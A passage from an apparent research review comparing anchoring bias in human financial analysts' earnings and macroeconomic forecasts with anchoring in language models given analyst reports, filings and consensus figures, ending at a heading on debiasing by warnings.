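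Forecasting events that have not happened yet avoids both problems. In August 2025, the AIA team ran its system on open markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 questions that had closed by the end of the month, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the difference is too small to show which was better on so few questions. Andrews and Sarkar's measure needs no outcomes, so it can be used on more distant forecasts. They asked gpt-oss-120b about stock returns two, five and ten years in the future and found average guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008. Adding high and low stray numbers to such questions and recording which way the answers moved would test for anchoring without any chance that the model remembered the result.

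## How financial analysts anchor

Financial analysts forecast company profits, and the true figures usually come out within a year. Researchers can therefore look for anchoring in large archives of real forecasts by checking whether the errors depend on a suspected anchor. They can't assign the anchors at random, so most of their findings have more than one possible explanation. The best-documented anchors are the typical forecast for an industry and, among forecasters of economic data, the latest values of the series they are forecasting.

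### The industry median

Analysts most often forecast earnings per share (EPS), a company's profit divided by its number of shares. The number of shares is largely arbitrary. A company with a profit of $10,000 has an EPS of $0.10 if it has issued 100,000 shares and $10 if it has issued 1,000.

Cen, Hilary and Wei (2010), in *The Role of Anchoring Bias in the Equity Market*, described these two companies to six analysts from leading investment banks. The companies differed only in their share counts, so neither was more likely than the other to double or halve its EPS. The median EPS forecast in their industry was about $1.50. Five of the six analysts thought the $0.10 company was more likely to double its EPS, and the same five thought the $10 company was more likely to halve it.

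Six interviews prove little, but Cen and colleagues also tested the idea on US data from 1983 to 2005, with an average of 2,699 companies a month. They compared each company's consensus forecast with the median for its industry:

relative EPS = (company's forecast EPS − industry median forecast) ÷ |industry median forecast|

If the forecast is $3 and the industry median is $1.50, relative EPS is 1. The median partly reflects how the industry is doing, but its level in dollars depends on how many shares each company has issued. If an industry has only two companies, with forecasts of $2.00 and $2.10, the median is $2.05. If the second company then doubles its number of shares, its forecast drops to $1.05 and the median to about $1.53, although neither business has changed. The median is therefore a nearly irrelevant anchor for the first company's EPS.

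Analysts who anchor on the median will forecast EPS too high for companies below it and too low for companies above it. To test this, Cen and colleagues measured how far the forecast exceeded the actual EPS, as a fraction of the actual EPS. We call this measure optimism because it has the opposite sign to the forecast error defined earlier. When relative EPS was one standard deviation higher, optimism was lower by about 0.04, or 7% of its average.

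That average of 0.60 is misleading because the measure divides by profit, so a few companies with profits near zero can push it up. The median was only 0.03. Cen and colleagues report that their results also hold when they divide by the share price instead. Random mistakes in the forecasts can't explain the pattern either. A forecast that is too high by chance raises both relative EPS and optimism, so random mistakes would produce the opposite pattern.

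The size of the effect depended heavily on the size of the company. The table compares the fifth of companies with the highest relative EPS with the fifth that had the lowest:

| Highest fifth minus lowest fifth | Smallest companies | Largest companies | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism of the forecasts | −0.253 | −0.016 | – |
| Monthly return, adjusted for risk | 1.42% | 0.35% | 0.76% |
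| Three-day return around earnings announcements | 0.51% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The difference in optimism was a quarter of actual EPS among the smallest companies, but under 2% and only borderline significant among the largest. The effect was also stronger in industries where the median had been stable for two years, as one would expect if analysts had come to see that median as normal. The effect seemed weaker among analysts at large brokerage firms, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

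Forecasts of long-term growth showed a similar pattern. Companies in the lowest fifth had grown by 6.8% a year over the previous five years, and analysts expected them to grow by 22.3%. Companies in the highest fifth had grown by 16.6%, and analysts expected 12.4%. Some of this is reasonable, since depressed profits often recover. But over the next two years analysts cut their growth forecasts about three times as fast for the lowest fifth as for the highest fifth, which suggests they had expected too much recovery.

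The returns in the table come from buying the high group and selling the low group short (selling borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls). If investors believe the analysts, they will pay too much for companies with low relative EPS and too little for those with high relative EPS, and prices will correct when the companies report their actual profits. About 16% of the yearly return came in the three-day windows around earnings announcements, which made up less than 5% of trading days. If the return were a reward for bearing risk, it would have accumulated more evenly. But returns are only indirect evidence about analysts, because investors could make the same mistake without reading any forecasts.

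Cen and colleagues also tried other anchors. A company's share price relative to its industry's median price did not predict returns. The gap between forecast EPS and the last reported EPS did predict them, but the same kind of strategy earned only 0.21% a month.

### Stock splits

Stock splits come closer to an experiment. In a two-for-one split, a company replaces each share with two, which halves its EPS and leaves the business as it was. Suppose analysts put 10% of the weight on an industry median of $1.50:

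| EPS the company deserves | Forecast before the split | Forecast after the split |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00, then $2.00 | $3.75 (6% too low) | $1.95 (2.5% too low) |
| $1.00, then $0.50 | $1.05 (5% too high) | $0.60 (20% too high) |

The split makes both forecasts more optimistic relative to the company's profits, and the effect is larger for the company that was already below the median. Managers who understand this have a reason to split their shares. Cen and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in relative EPS increased the odds of a split by about 5%.

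They then matched companies that split their shares with similar companies that did not. Analysts raised their forecasts more for the companies that split, and by far the most for those with low relative EPS. Higher forecasts alone don't show anchoring, because a split can also signal that managers are confident. But the forecasts also became too optimistic on average, which wouldn't happen if analysts had read that signal correctly. In the group with the highest relative EPS, forecasts became less optimistic after a split. This doesn't fit a simple pull toward the median, which predicts that they would become more optimistic, but by less than in other groups.

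### Evidence from China

In *Analysts’ forecast anchoring and discontinuous market reaction* (2024), Fan, Xiong and colleagues tested whether analysts anchor on the industry median in their forecasts for Chinese stocks. They found anchoring only when forecasts were below the median. Forecasts without anchoring preceded higher, positive returns, while anchored forecasts had no influence on later returns.

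A pull toward the median should affect companies on both sides of it, so anchoring alone doesn't explain the Chinese result. Either analysts treat the median as a minimum that weak companies ought to reach, or something else offsets the pull on forecasts for companies above it. General optimism could do that by raising the forecasts that anchoring lowers.

### Past values of economic data

The best-known test for anchoring on past values used forecasts by economists, not equity analysts. *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices* (Campbell and Sharpe, 2007) examined forecasts of monthly US figures such as retail sales, consumer confidence and inflation, from the early 1990s to March 2006. Campbell and Sharpe suspected that the consensus forecast for, say, January's retail sales growth stayed too close to December's figure.

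Their test assumes that the forecast F mixes the best available estimate E with a past average h, and puts weight w on the best estimate:

F = wE + (1 − w)h

Nobody can observe E directly, but rearranging gives E = (F − (1 − w)h) ÷ w. If E is right on average, the expected forecast error is E − F, so

expected error = ((1 − w) ÷ w) × (F − h)

Suppose w is 0.75, the past average is 100 and the best estimate is 140. The forecast is 0.75 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 130. This is 30 above the past average, so the expected error is (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × 30 = 10, the distance from 130 to 140.

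A researcher can therefore regress past errors on F − h. If forecasters weight past values correctly, the slope is zero. The best estimate E already uses past values properly, so 1 − w measures the excess weight. This weight equals the slope divided by one plus the slope. In the example, the slope is a third and the excess weight is a quarter.

Campbell and Sharpe ran this regression on ten series, using either the previous month's value or the average of the previous three months as h. With the better-fitting choice, the slope was positive and significant for eight of the ten. The slope for consumer confidence was 0.71, which implies a weight of about 40% on the previous month. For retail sales it was 0.25, which implies a weight of 20% on the anchor. The gap between forecast and anchor explained a quarter of the variation in the retail sales errors, compared with an average of about 11%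 across the series, excluding core inflation.

Forecasters who were too cautious in general could also produce a slope like this, even if past values did not influence them. To test for this, Campbell and Sharpe gave the forecast and the past value separate coefficients. If forecasters anchor on the past value, the two coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign, and for consumer confidence they were 0.76 and −0.74. Core inflation was the only series that clearly failed this test.

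Bond traders seem to have known about the bias. When the figures came out, US Treasury yields responded within minutes to the part of the error that the regression could not predict, but hardly at all to the predictable part. Stock investors may be less careful, since Birz, Dutta and Yu found in *Economic forecasts, anchoring bias, and stock returns* that share prices did respond to the predictable part of economic announcements.

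### Do efficient forecasters fail the test?

Hess and Orbe (2011), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, argue that the anchoring result is a statistical artifact. They repeated the test on 23 series and found significant slopes for 18, two of which were negative. They then used the slopes to correct each month's forecasts, estimating them from only the previous ten years, as a forecaster at the time could have done. The corrections significantly improved the forecasts for two series, significantly worsened them for two others and made no clear difference to the rest.

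Hess and Orbe argue that forecasters also use the news and other economic figures, so their forecasts rightly differ from what a series' past values alone suggest. They split each slope into a part due to poor use of past values and a part due to this additional information. The additional information accounted for more than half of the slope in 11 of the 16 series with a significantly positive slope. Hess and Orbe conclude that most of the apparent anchoring comes from efficient forecasting rather than irrationality.

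This conclusion goes too far. Suppose past values suggest 100 and other news justifies 140. A forecaster who makes full use of the news says 140 and is right on average. If the forecaster does this every month, the errors are unrelated to F − h and the slope is zero, however much the forecaster knows. The slope is positive only if the forecaster underuses the news, for example by stopping at 130. Hess and Orbe's formula would attribute that whole slope to additional information, because the forecaster made no mistake about the past values, but moving too little from 100 in response to news is what anchoring on 100 would produce.

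The forecasters beat the best statistical models based on past values alone in all 23 series, and by a significant margin in 20. This shows that they have useful information, but they could still give it too little weight.

The failed corrections are a better argument, but they show only that the bias is usually too small or too unstable to exploit, not that it is absent. If the anchor explains 11% of the variation in the errors, even a perfect correction reduces the typical error by less than 6%. Slopes estimated from ten years of data are also imprecise. For consumer confidence they ranged from −0.31 to 1.43 over the years, and applying a wrong slope can easily add more error than the correction removes. Even so, consumer confidence was one of the two series that improved, with a typical error nearly 8% smaller. Campbell and Sharpe had estimated an excess weight of about 40% for that series.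 Hess and Orbe themselves accept that some behavioural bias may remain.

Their objection therefore counts against the claim that anchoring is large and stable in every economic series, but it doesn't show that the forecasters were efficient. It is also weaker against the work on industry medians, because richer information about a company doesn't explain why forecasts should depend on how many shares it has issued.

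### The 52-week high, first impressions and round numbers

Financial websites and newspapers often show a share's highest price in the past 52 weeks. *Does anchoring impede investors' interpretation of earnings news?* (Li, 2017) describes research by Li, Thomas George and Chuan-Yang Hwang on how this number affects investors' response to earnings news. Suppose a share trades at $98, its 52-week high is $100, and good news justifies a price of $110. Investors who anchor on the high may think the price already reflects the news and stop bidding at $102. The price then rises the remaining $8 slowly over the following months. Investors can also underreact to bad news when a share is already far below its high, because they are reluctant to push the price down further.

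This research is about the prices investors pay, not analysts' forecasts. A comparable test for analysts would check whether they raise their earnings-per-share forecasts too little after good news when the share price is near its high.

An analyst's first opinion of a company can also affect later forecasts, even if it doesn't contain a number. In *Unpacking analyst forecast bias*, Gong, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 97 professional analysts the accounts of an invented hotel company. Some were told that they had previously rated the stock a "strong buy", and others that they had rated it "neutral". All of them saw a previous consensus forecast of $1.48 in earnings per share (EPS). The analysts then read four management announcements and revised their EPS forecasts, either after each announcement or once at the end.

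Among analysts with a "strong buy" rating, those who revised after each announcement gave higher forecasts than those who revised once. Among neutral analysts, the timing made no significant difference. Gong and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, which can affect the forecast at each revision. The mechanism resembles selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings supporting facts to mind. But the experiment does not measure numeric anchoring, because everyone saw the same $1.48. The company was also invented, so there was no actual EPS to judge the forecasts against.

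Rounding can look like anchoring too. If an analyst rounds every forecast to the nearest five cents and news moves their estimate from $1.48 to $1.52, they will publish $1.50 both times, and a tester might conclude that they anchored on the old forecast. Rounding to five cents changes a forecast by at most 2.5 cents, which is a quarter of an EPS of $0.10 but only 0.25% of an EPS of $10. It raises forecasts about as often as it lowers them, so it can't explain the optimism about companies below the industry median.

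Campbell and Sharpe had a similar problem with core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices. The consensus forecast was 0.2% in 117 of 176 months. That left little variation for the regression to use, and they considered the series poorly suited to the test. Round EPS figures may also have causes other than the analyst's own thinking. Cen and colleagues cite work by Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser suggesting that executives try to beat prominent EPS thresholds, so a forecast of exactly $1.50 might reflect a company's own target.

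### How much expertise helps

Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008), in *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases?*, compared how the same anchors affected people with more and less experience, which archives of forecasts seldom show. They ran three controlled experiments with 300 Scandinavian financial professionals and 213 university students, varying the background information people received before estimating long-term stock returns.

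The students' estimates shifted a great deal toward the starting value. The professionals' estimates shifted much less, but still enough to matter economically, and the effect remained when Kaustia and colleagues looked only at the more experienced professionals. The professionals were unaware that historical returns had influenced their expectations, so it is risky to rely on experts to notice and correct their own anchoring.

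Expertise could reduce anchoring because professionals are better at judging which numbers deserve weight, or because they have firmer views about stock returns before the experiment starts. The second explanation would match the finding that language models anchor less when they are more certain. Historical returns are also partly informative, so it is sensible to adjust an estimate somewhat toward them, and the students may have had good reason to adjust further because they knew less. Comparing how far professionals and students move toward an explicitly random number would separate these explanations better.

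Experts in other fields also anchor, including the trial judges described earlier. Cen and colleagues cite a study by Northcraft and Neale in which property experts anchored in their own field and were less likely than amateurs to admit using mental shortcuts of this kind.

### Explanations that need no anchoring

Analysts have reasons to publish forecasts that differ from their best estimates. Tomfort and Wiegand (2020), in *Anchoring among German Financial Analysts*, explain that analysts depend on a company's managers for information, and that managers prefer to deal with analysts who are favourable to the company. Banks that employ analysts may also want the company's business. Analysts therefore tend to be optimistic early in the year. Managers later guide expectations down so that the company can beat them when it reports its results. Tomfort and Wiegand cite an estimate that forecasts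 fall by an average of 12% over the year and end up slightly too low.

The wish to please management complicates any test of anchoring on last year's profit. Suppose a company earned $2.00 per share last year. If the evidence supports a forecast of $2.40 this year, anchoring pulls the forecast down while the wish to please management pushes it up. If the evidence supports $1.60, both push it up. A researcher who studies only companies with falling profits could easily mistake the wish to please management for anchoring. The same reasoning may explain the Chinese result, since anchoring and optimism push forecasts in the same direction when they are below the industry median and in opposite directions when they are above it. It explains less well why US forecasts became more optimistic after stock splits, because a company's managers are no more useful as a source after a split than before.

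Career concerns can also make analysts herd, but only moving toward the average of each other's forecasts leaves that average unchanged, so simple herding does not explain why a consensus is too close to last month's figure. In a later draft, Campbell and Sharpe discuss a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen that does explain it. In the model, forecasters can find it best to give too little weight to their private information and too much to what everybody already knows. Campbell and Sharpe accept that their results may reflect such a strategy.

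Incentives can also push forecasters apart. Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2018), in *Predictable Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts and Their Impact Across Asset Classes*, cite a theory by Laster and colleagues that forecasters sometimes depart from the consensus to win publicity. Félix and colleagues studied 43 US indicators from 1997 to 2016. They found that forecasters anchored on the previous figure, but also that lopsidedness in the forecasts predicted the errors. They measured lopsidedness as the difference between the mean and median forecasts, because a few forecasts far above the rest raise the mean above the median. They interpret this result as a sign that some forecasters have private information and use it strategically. Since their anchoring test is a version of Campbell and Sharpe's, it can't by itself show whether forecasters anchor unintentionally or stay close to the previous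 figure on purpose.

Slow information can make forecasts look anchored even when no forecaster is biased or strategic. Collecting data and revising a forecast take time, so some forecasters may not have updated since last month. Suppose a quarter of them still forecast 100 and the other three quarters have moved to the best estimate of 140. The average forecast is 130, as in the earlier example with w = 0.75, although no individual has mixed the two numbers. In research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Fuhrer suggests that people who don't know how the economy works may start from the latest median forecast because it summarises what many others know. This is a sensible use of an informative anchor for someone with little information.

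Averaging creates a similar problem even if everyone is up to date. Suppose all forecasters know a public figure of 100, and each also has an equally precise private estimate. The private estimates vary but average 140, which is the true value. Under Bayes' rule, each forecaster should go halfway from 100 to their private estimate, so the average forecast is 120, which is 20 too low. Averaging cancels the random errors in the private estimates, but it doesn't remove the weight that everyone gave to the public figure. A consensus can therefore fail Campbell and Sharpe's test even when each forecaster uses their information efficiently.

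To rule this out, researchers can run the test on each person's own forecasts. If forecasters weigh their own information correctly, their errors will be unrelated to the gap between their forecast and the anchor, even when the consensus fails the test. Forecasters who anchor, or who shade their forecasts for strategic reasons, will still fail. Separating anchoring from strategic shading requires an experiment like that of Kaustia and colleagues, in which the experimenter sets the anchor and participants aren't forecasting for a manager or employer.

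## Language models doing the analyst's job

Researchers have given language models the same company reports that analysts read and asked them for the same forecasts. Most tested the models' accuracy. Only a few changed an opinion or a number in the material to see whether the answer changed. Their results suggest that models rely heavily on analysts' opinions and that small models often neglect numbers that matter. It is still unknown whether models anchor more or less than analysts do.

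### Forecasting earnings from company filings

In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 13 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to forecast US companies' earnings per share for the next quarter. Each prompt contained management's discussion of the business from a quarterly filing and a summary of analysts' forecasts from before the filing. It also gave the company's rank among companies that filed on the same day, on measures such as revenue and debt.

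The models answered in two formats. In the direct format, they gave an EPS figure. In the other, they gave only a change to the analysts' consensus (their mean forecast), and the researchers added the two. If the consensus was $1.20 and the model answered −0.05, its forecast was $1.15.

| Average across models | Direct forecast | Change to the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts inside the analysts' range | 41.1% | 59.5% |
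| Percentile among the analysts | 43.4 | 54.3 |
| Mean absolute error against reported EPS | – | 10.798 higher |
| Smaller error than the median analyst | – | 1.2 points more often (not significant) |
| Smaller error than the best analyst | – | 7.4 points less often |

The second format builds the anchor into the answer by asking for a change from the consensus, so a model that always answered 0 would match the consensus exactly without reading the filing. The models were also instructed to keep the change close to zero unless the filing gave strong evidence for a revision. This format should produce more forecasts near those of the analysts, so the increase does not by itself show a bias.

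If anything, the increase is surprisingly small. The mean of a set of forecasts always lies within their range, so a model that always answered 0 would fall inside it every time. These models' forecasts were far enough from the consensus to fall outside the range on about 40% of filings.

The direct format isn't an unanchored comparison either, because its prompt also contained the consensus and told the models to use it as an anchor. To measure the anchoring effect, a tester would have to raise or lower the consensus in the prompt while leaving the filing unchanged.

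The error figure is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues give no unit for it, and it can't be a typical increase in dollars, since few companies earn close to $10 a share in a quarter. The prompt limited the change to between −3 and 3. If the models kept to that limit and the unit is dollars, their error could exceed the consensus error by at most $3, so the consensus must have been wrong by at least $7.80 on average. A few extreme cases probably dominate the mean. The models also beat the median analyst about equally often in both formats, which would be impossible if their typical error had grown that much. They beat the best analyst less often, partly because a forecast near the middle of a group is seldom the closest to the outcome.

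The average percentile is also a poor measure of how close a model stays to the consensus. A model whose forecasts are below every analyst's half the time and above every analyst's the other half has an average percentile of 50. In the direct format, 35% of forecasts were below the analysts' whole range and 24% were above it.

Neither format produced better forecasts than the analysts'. The strongest models in the direct format beat the median analyst on 40 to 43% of filings, even though the models were given filings that came out after the analysts made their forecasts. The filings date from 2001 to 2024, so the results may also have been in some models' training data. All 13 models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a leading commercial model might do better.

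### Following a false rating

Analysts also publish ratings, which advise investors to buy, hold or sell a stock. A rating is a verbal anchor that can pull a judgement toward itself, but it contains no number, so nobody can calculate an anchor index for it. A model that adopts a rating may also be deferring to the analyst as an expert.

*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) collected 8,868 analyst reports of about 4,000 tokens each. The first sentence of every report gave the analyst's rating as bullish, neutral or bearish. The study asked 19 models for their own rating after reading the original report, the report without its first sentence, or the report with a randomly chosen false rating in that sentence.

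The models adopted the false rating in 11 to 60% of cases, with an average of about 38%. Some of these matches are coincidences. When GPT-5.1 could not see a rating, it disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports. Since the false rating was one of the two that the analyst had not given, GPT-5.1 would have matched it about half that often, or 6.3% of the time, without being influenced at all. It actually matched 33.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other models, along with their accuracy:

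| Model | Matches the false rating | Expected by coincidence | Accuracy with true rating | Accuracy without rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.5% | 6.3% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 5.3% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35.9% | 10.3% | 33.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 7.8% | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 10.6% | 33.1% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 11.5% | 6.2% | 32.9% | 26.7% |

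Giving some weight to a genuine rating is reasonable, because the analyst may know things the report leaves out. It is harder to justify adopting a rating that thousands of words of analysis contradict. Larger models were not clearly less likely to follow false ratings. GPT-4.1 did so four times as often as Gemma-7B, a much older and smaller model.

The accuracy figures are less informative. Hu and Zhao compared each rating with the stock's later return, counting 30% of stocks as bullish, 30% as bearish and 40% as neutral. The analysts rated 72% bullish and only 0.3% bearish, and were right about 33% of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time, more often than the analysts or any of the models.

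Removing the true rating raised the commercial models' accuracy by less than one point but lowered that of eight open models by roughly five to seven points. The open models' losses are puzzling. Gemma-7B, for example, still agreed with the analyst on 87.6% of reports, so its accuracy could fall that far only if the analyst was right on more than half of the rest, compared with a third of reports overall. The experiment therefore shows that ratings influence models, but not whether the models forecast better without them.

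### Which inputs change a forecast

A model can also give a number too little weight. For *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) wrote artificial earnings announcements in which the actual EPS stayed the same while the stated consensus changed. An EPS of $2.00, for example, beats a consensus of $1.70 but misses one of $2.30. Khaybullina separately reversed the share price's movement over the previous 20 days and the tone of a comment that added no facts. Six small models then predicted whether the stock would do well or badly the next day. The table shows the effect of each reversal, in percentage points, on their preference for the positive answer. The last column shows how often each model correctly identified whether earnings had beaten the consensus.

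| Model | Past price | Tone | Earnings surprise | Recognised beat or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 4.0 | −0.15 | 55% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.6 | 30.4 | −0.19 | 64% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.3 | 6.5 | −0.08 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.8 | 45.0 | 6.57 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 9.8 | 86.80 | 96% |

The consensus had almost no effect on the four smallest models, but they could hardly tell which of two numbers was larger, so this isn't resistance to an anchor. Phi-3.5-mini could usually tell, yet the tone of a comment that contained no information affected its forecast about seven times as much as the earnings surprise did. Only Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the comparison with the consensus, and its scores still shifted by an average of 5.7 points when the prompt mentioned the colour of an office.

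The role a prompt assigns can change how a model interprets the same figures. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, gave 12 models passages from 3,575 company filings and told them to act as, for example, a short seller or a risk manager. The models had to score the evidence neutrally from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). For the four roles in the main analysis, the assigned role shifted the score by 0.20 on average, with a range from 0.02 for one Gemma model to 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B.

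Part of the effect could have come from retrieval, the step in which software selects passages from a long document, because a short seller's query might bring up more of the bad news. But 69% of the effect remained when every role received the same passages. Controlling which numbers the model receives would therefore not be enough to make it interpret them neutrally.

A valuation question that mentions an old share price comes closer to an ordinary anchoring test. Schmitt (2026), in *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions*, describes a study by Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans that put 25 investment questions to 48 models, each in a neutral and a biased version. One question gave the models everything they needed to value a stock and added that it had traded at $50 a year earlier. The old price influenced their valuations, though less in newer models. Schmitt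 gives no effect sizes. An old price is also slightly more relevant than a random number because it reflects what investors believed at the time, so a model whose valuation is uncertain could reasonably give it a little weight.

Research on models' financial estimates goes back at least to 2024, when Nguyen published a study of anchoring that Huang and colleagues cite. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), Chen, Green and colleagues found that a model's return forecasts gave too much weight to recent performance, much as people's do. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much.

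The finding by Chen and colleagues also shows why one has to specify the anchor. Suppose a stock rose from $100 to $110 last month, and the best forecast for next month is a 1% gain. A forecaster who puts 20% of the weight on last month's 10% return will predict 2.8%. This forecast is too close to last month's return, but it implies a price of about $113.10, which is further from the current $110 than the best forecast of $111.10. It would therefore look anchored in a test based on returns and the opposite in a test based on prices.

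### Models and analysts compared

Researchers have mostly tested analysts and models on different anchors. The best evidence on analysts concerns industry medians, and the best evidence on economic forecasters concerns the latest value of a series. Tests on models have used random numbers, figures from supposed experts, market prices and ratings. None of the model studies described here tested the industry median. One easy way to test it would be to ask models the question that Cen and colleagues put to six analysts, about two companies with different share counts.

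The direction of the errors also differs. Analysts' EPS forecasts tend to be too high, as *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) confirms in about 460,000 forecasts for US companies from 2012 to 2019. The direct forecasts in Wang and colleagues' study were on average slightly lower than the analysts', which might have corrected some of that optimism, but they were no more accurate. Chen and colleagues found the model too optimistic about stock returns.

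Models usually anchor in the same direction as people, which is not true of every bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, all seven models anchored in the human direction, but their responses to framing (describing the same facts as a gain or a loss) and to potential losses went the opposite way. Keshavarz and colleagues instead found that newer models were more averse to losses, as people are. Loss aversion may depend on the question, since its measured size varied widely across the five items in the seven-model study. Even where the direction matches, Valencia-Clavijo warns against inferring that the underlying process is the same.

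Expertise seems to reduce anchoring in people, since financial professionals anchored less than students in Kaustia and colleagues' experiments. The closest equivalent in a model is training on financial text. Wang and colleagues included five models with such training and report that they were not consistently better at ranking stocks by their later returns. They did not measure whether the training reduced anchoring. General ability may matter more. Bini, Cong and colleagues found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) that large, advanced models often responded rationally in tasks about beliefs, such as forecasting, while their choices in tasks about preferences became more like people's.

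Uncertainty probably increases anchoring in both models and analysts. Models anchor more when their probabilities are spread over several answers. When analysts forecast for small companies, which are usually harder to forecast, their errors depended much more on the industry median than they did for large companies. The evidence for analysts is less direct, because small companies differ from large ones in other ways and nobody measured how uncertain the analysts were.

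The clearest difference between a model and a human analyst is that the model has no career to protect and no need to please a company's management. This makes its errors easier to interpret but does not make its forecasts neutral. Models learn from text written by people with such incentives, and in Asaad and colleagues' study, assigned roles changed models' judgements without any reward. A bank that tells a model to act as its sell-side analyst could bring back some of the optimism it hoped to avoid.

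Analysts also get feedback, because companies report their actual earnings every quarter. Decades of this feedback have not removed the errors that Cen and colleagues found, perhaps because the errors are small or because analysts have reasons to keep making them. A model does not learn from its past forecasts unless someone retrains it or puts the results in the prompt. The second option worked in *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), where language model agents predicted market volatility after European Central Bank press conferences. Adding past values to the prompt largely removed the bias in their estimates. Past values are informative anchors, so moving toward them improved the estimates.

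### Why the two measures are not on one scale

A model's anchor index of 0.4 is not comparable to the 40% weight that Campbell and Sharpe estimated for consumer confidence. Their weight measures only the excess movement toward a number, while the anchor index also includes any movement that is reasonable because the number is informative.

Suppose last month's figure deserves 40% of the weight in a forecast and current news deserves 60%, but a forecaster gives each 50%. With h for last month's figure and n for what the news suggests:

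best estimate E = 0.4h + 0.6n

actual forecast F = 0.5h + 0.5n

If an experimenter raises h by 100 and leaves the news unchanged, the forecast rises by 50, so the anchor index is 0.5. In Campbell and Sharpe's formula, F = wE + (1 − w)h, news enters only through E, so 0.6w must equal 0.5. That makes w about 0.83 and the excess weight on h, 1 − w, about 0.17. The same forecaster therefore scores 0.5 on the anchor index and 0.17 on Campbell and Sharpe's measure. The two measures agree only when the anchor should get no weight, as when it comes from a wheel of fortune.

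Cen and colleagues' result for analysts is on yet another scale because it relates errors to a company's position in its industry. Converting it into an anchor index would require knowing what the same analysts would have forecast with a different industry median.

The data also come from different conditions. Experimenters choose anchors far apart, and Huang and colleagues chose questions that bring out the effect. In market data, the anchors are usually close to a sensible forecast and move with other news, and the researcher often sees only an average over many forecasters. Any of these differences might explain a higher number for models.

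### A direct comparison

To compare analysts and models directly, researchers would give both the same material on companies that have not yet reported their earnings, so that no model could have memorised the results. They would disguise the companies' names and block web searches. For each company, a separate group of analysts and a separate set of model runs would first forecast without an anchor, to measure how uncertain each group is.

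The remaining participants would see a high or a low number before they forecast. As in Jhang's experiment, the instructions would attribute the number to a random-number generator in one condition and to a credible source, here the consensus, in another. Once the companies had reported, the researchers could also calculate Campbell and Sharpe's excess weight from the same forecasts and compare the two measures. They should fix the models and prompts in advance, since Vaccaro got very different results just by varying such choices.

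The number of analysts needed is manageable. Suppose the anchors are 40% of a typical EPS apart and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 15%. An anchor index of 0.1 would then shift the average forecast by 4%, or about 0.27 standard deviations. Detecting this shift four times out of five takes roughly 225 forecasts after each anchor. Covering both anchors in one condition would take about 45 analysts forecasting ten companies each, or somewhat more because one analyst's forecasts are not fully independent. Gong and colleagues recruited 97 analysts for their experiment. Detecting a difference between analysts and models would take more people than detecting anchoring in either group.

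Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest is Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), in which GPT-4 had an anchor index of about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people on the same dataset. But the people were playing a game, not forecasting professionally, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Other studies compare people and models on the same task without assigning an anchor. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had models trade in an experimental market long used with people, and found that the models mostly kept prices near the asset's fundamental value. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) pairs each answer in a survey of chief financial officers with a model's answer for the same company and date. But the prompts include up to 12 of the executive's earlier answers, so a model could agree with the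 executive by staying close to those.

Bini and colleagues' forecasting experiments are useful because the right weight on the past is known. The models see a series of numbers and forecast the next one. Each value equals a constant, plus a fraction ρ of the previous value, plus random noise. Suppose the constant is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the last value is 100. The best forecast is 20. A model that answers 50 is behaving as if ρ were 0.5, and by Campbell and Sharpe's formula it puts an excess weight of 37.5% on the last value. The experiments were designed for people, so researchers could give professional analysts the same series and compare their excess weights with the models'.

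A cheaper start would be to give current models the questions that Kaustia and colleagues asked financial professionals in their experiments. Because the study may be in the models' training data, testers would first have to change the figures and wording, then check with a new group of professionals that the changes had not altered the anchoring effect.

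## Debiasing by changing how the forecaster reasons

Most advice on anchoring is to think differently, for example by watching out for the number, trying harder or arguing against it. Warnings and rewards do little to reduce anchoring in people, and similar prompts have done little for models. Arguing against the anchor has worked best for people, but nobody appears to have tested it properly on a model. Extra reasoning has reduced anchoring in some models on some kinds of question.

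A method can look successful because it makes a forecaster disregard every number, including the useful ones. Jhang guards against this by measuring source selectivity, which is the anchor index for a number from a supposedly reliable source minus the index for the same number from a random generator. From the results given earlier, it was about 0.46 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A warning that made Sol ignore both numbers would reduce its selectivity to zero, which would be a loss whenever the source deserved some trust. The model tests of warnings, reflection and fine-tuning measured only how far the answers moved, so they can't show whether the models also stopped using helpful numbers.

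### Warnings and instructions to ignore the anchor

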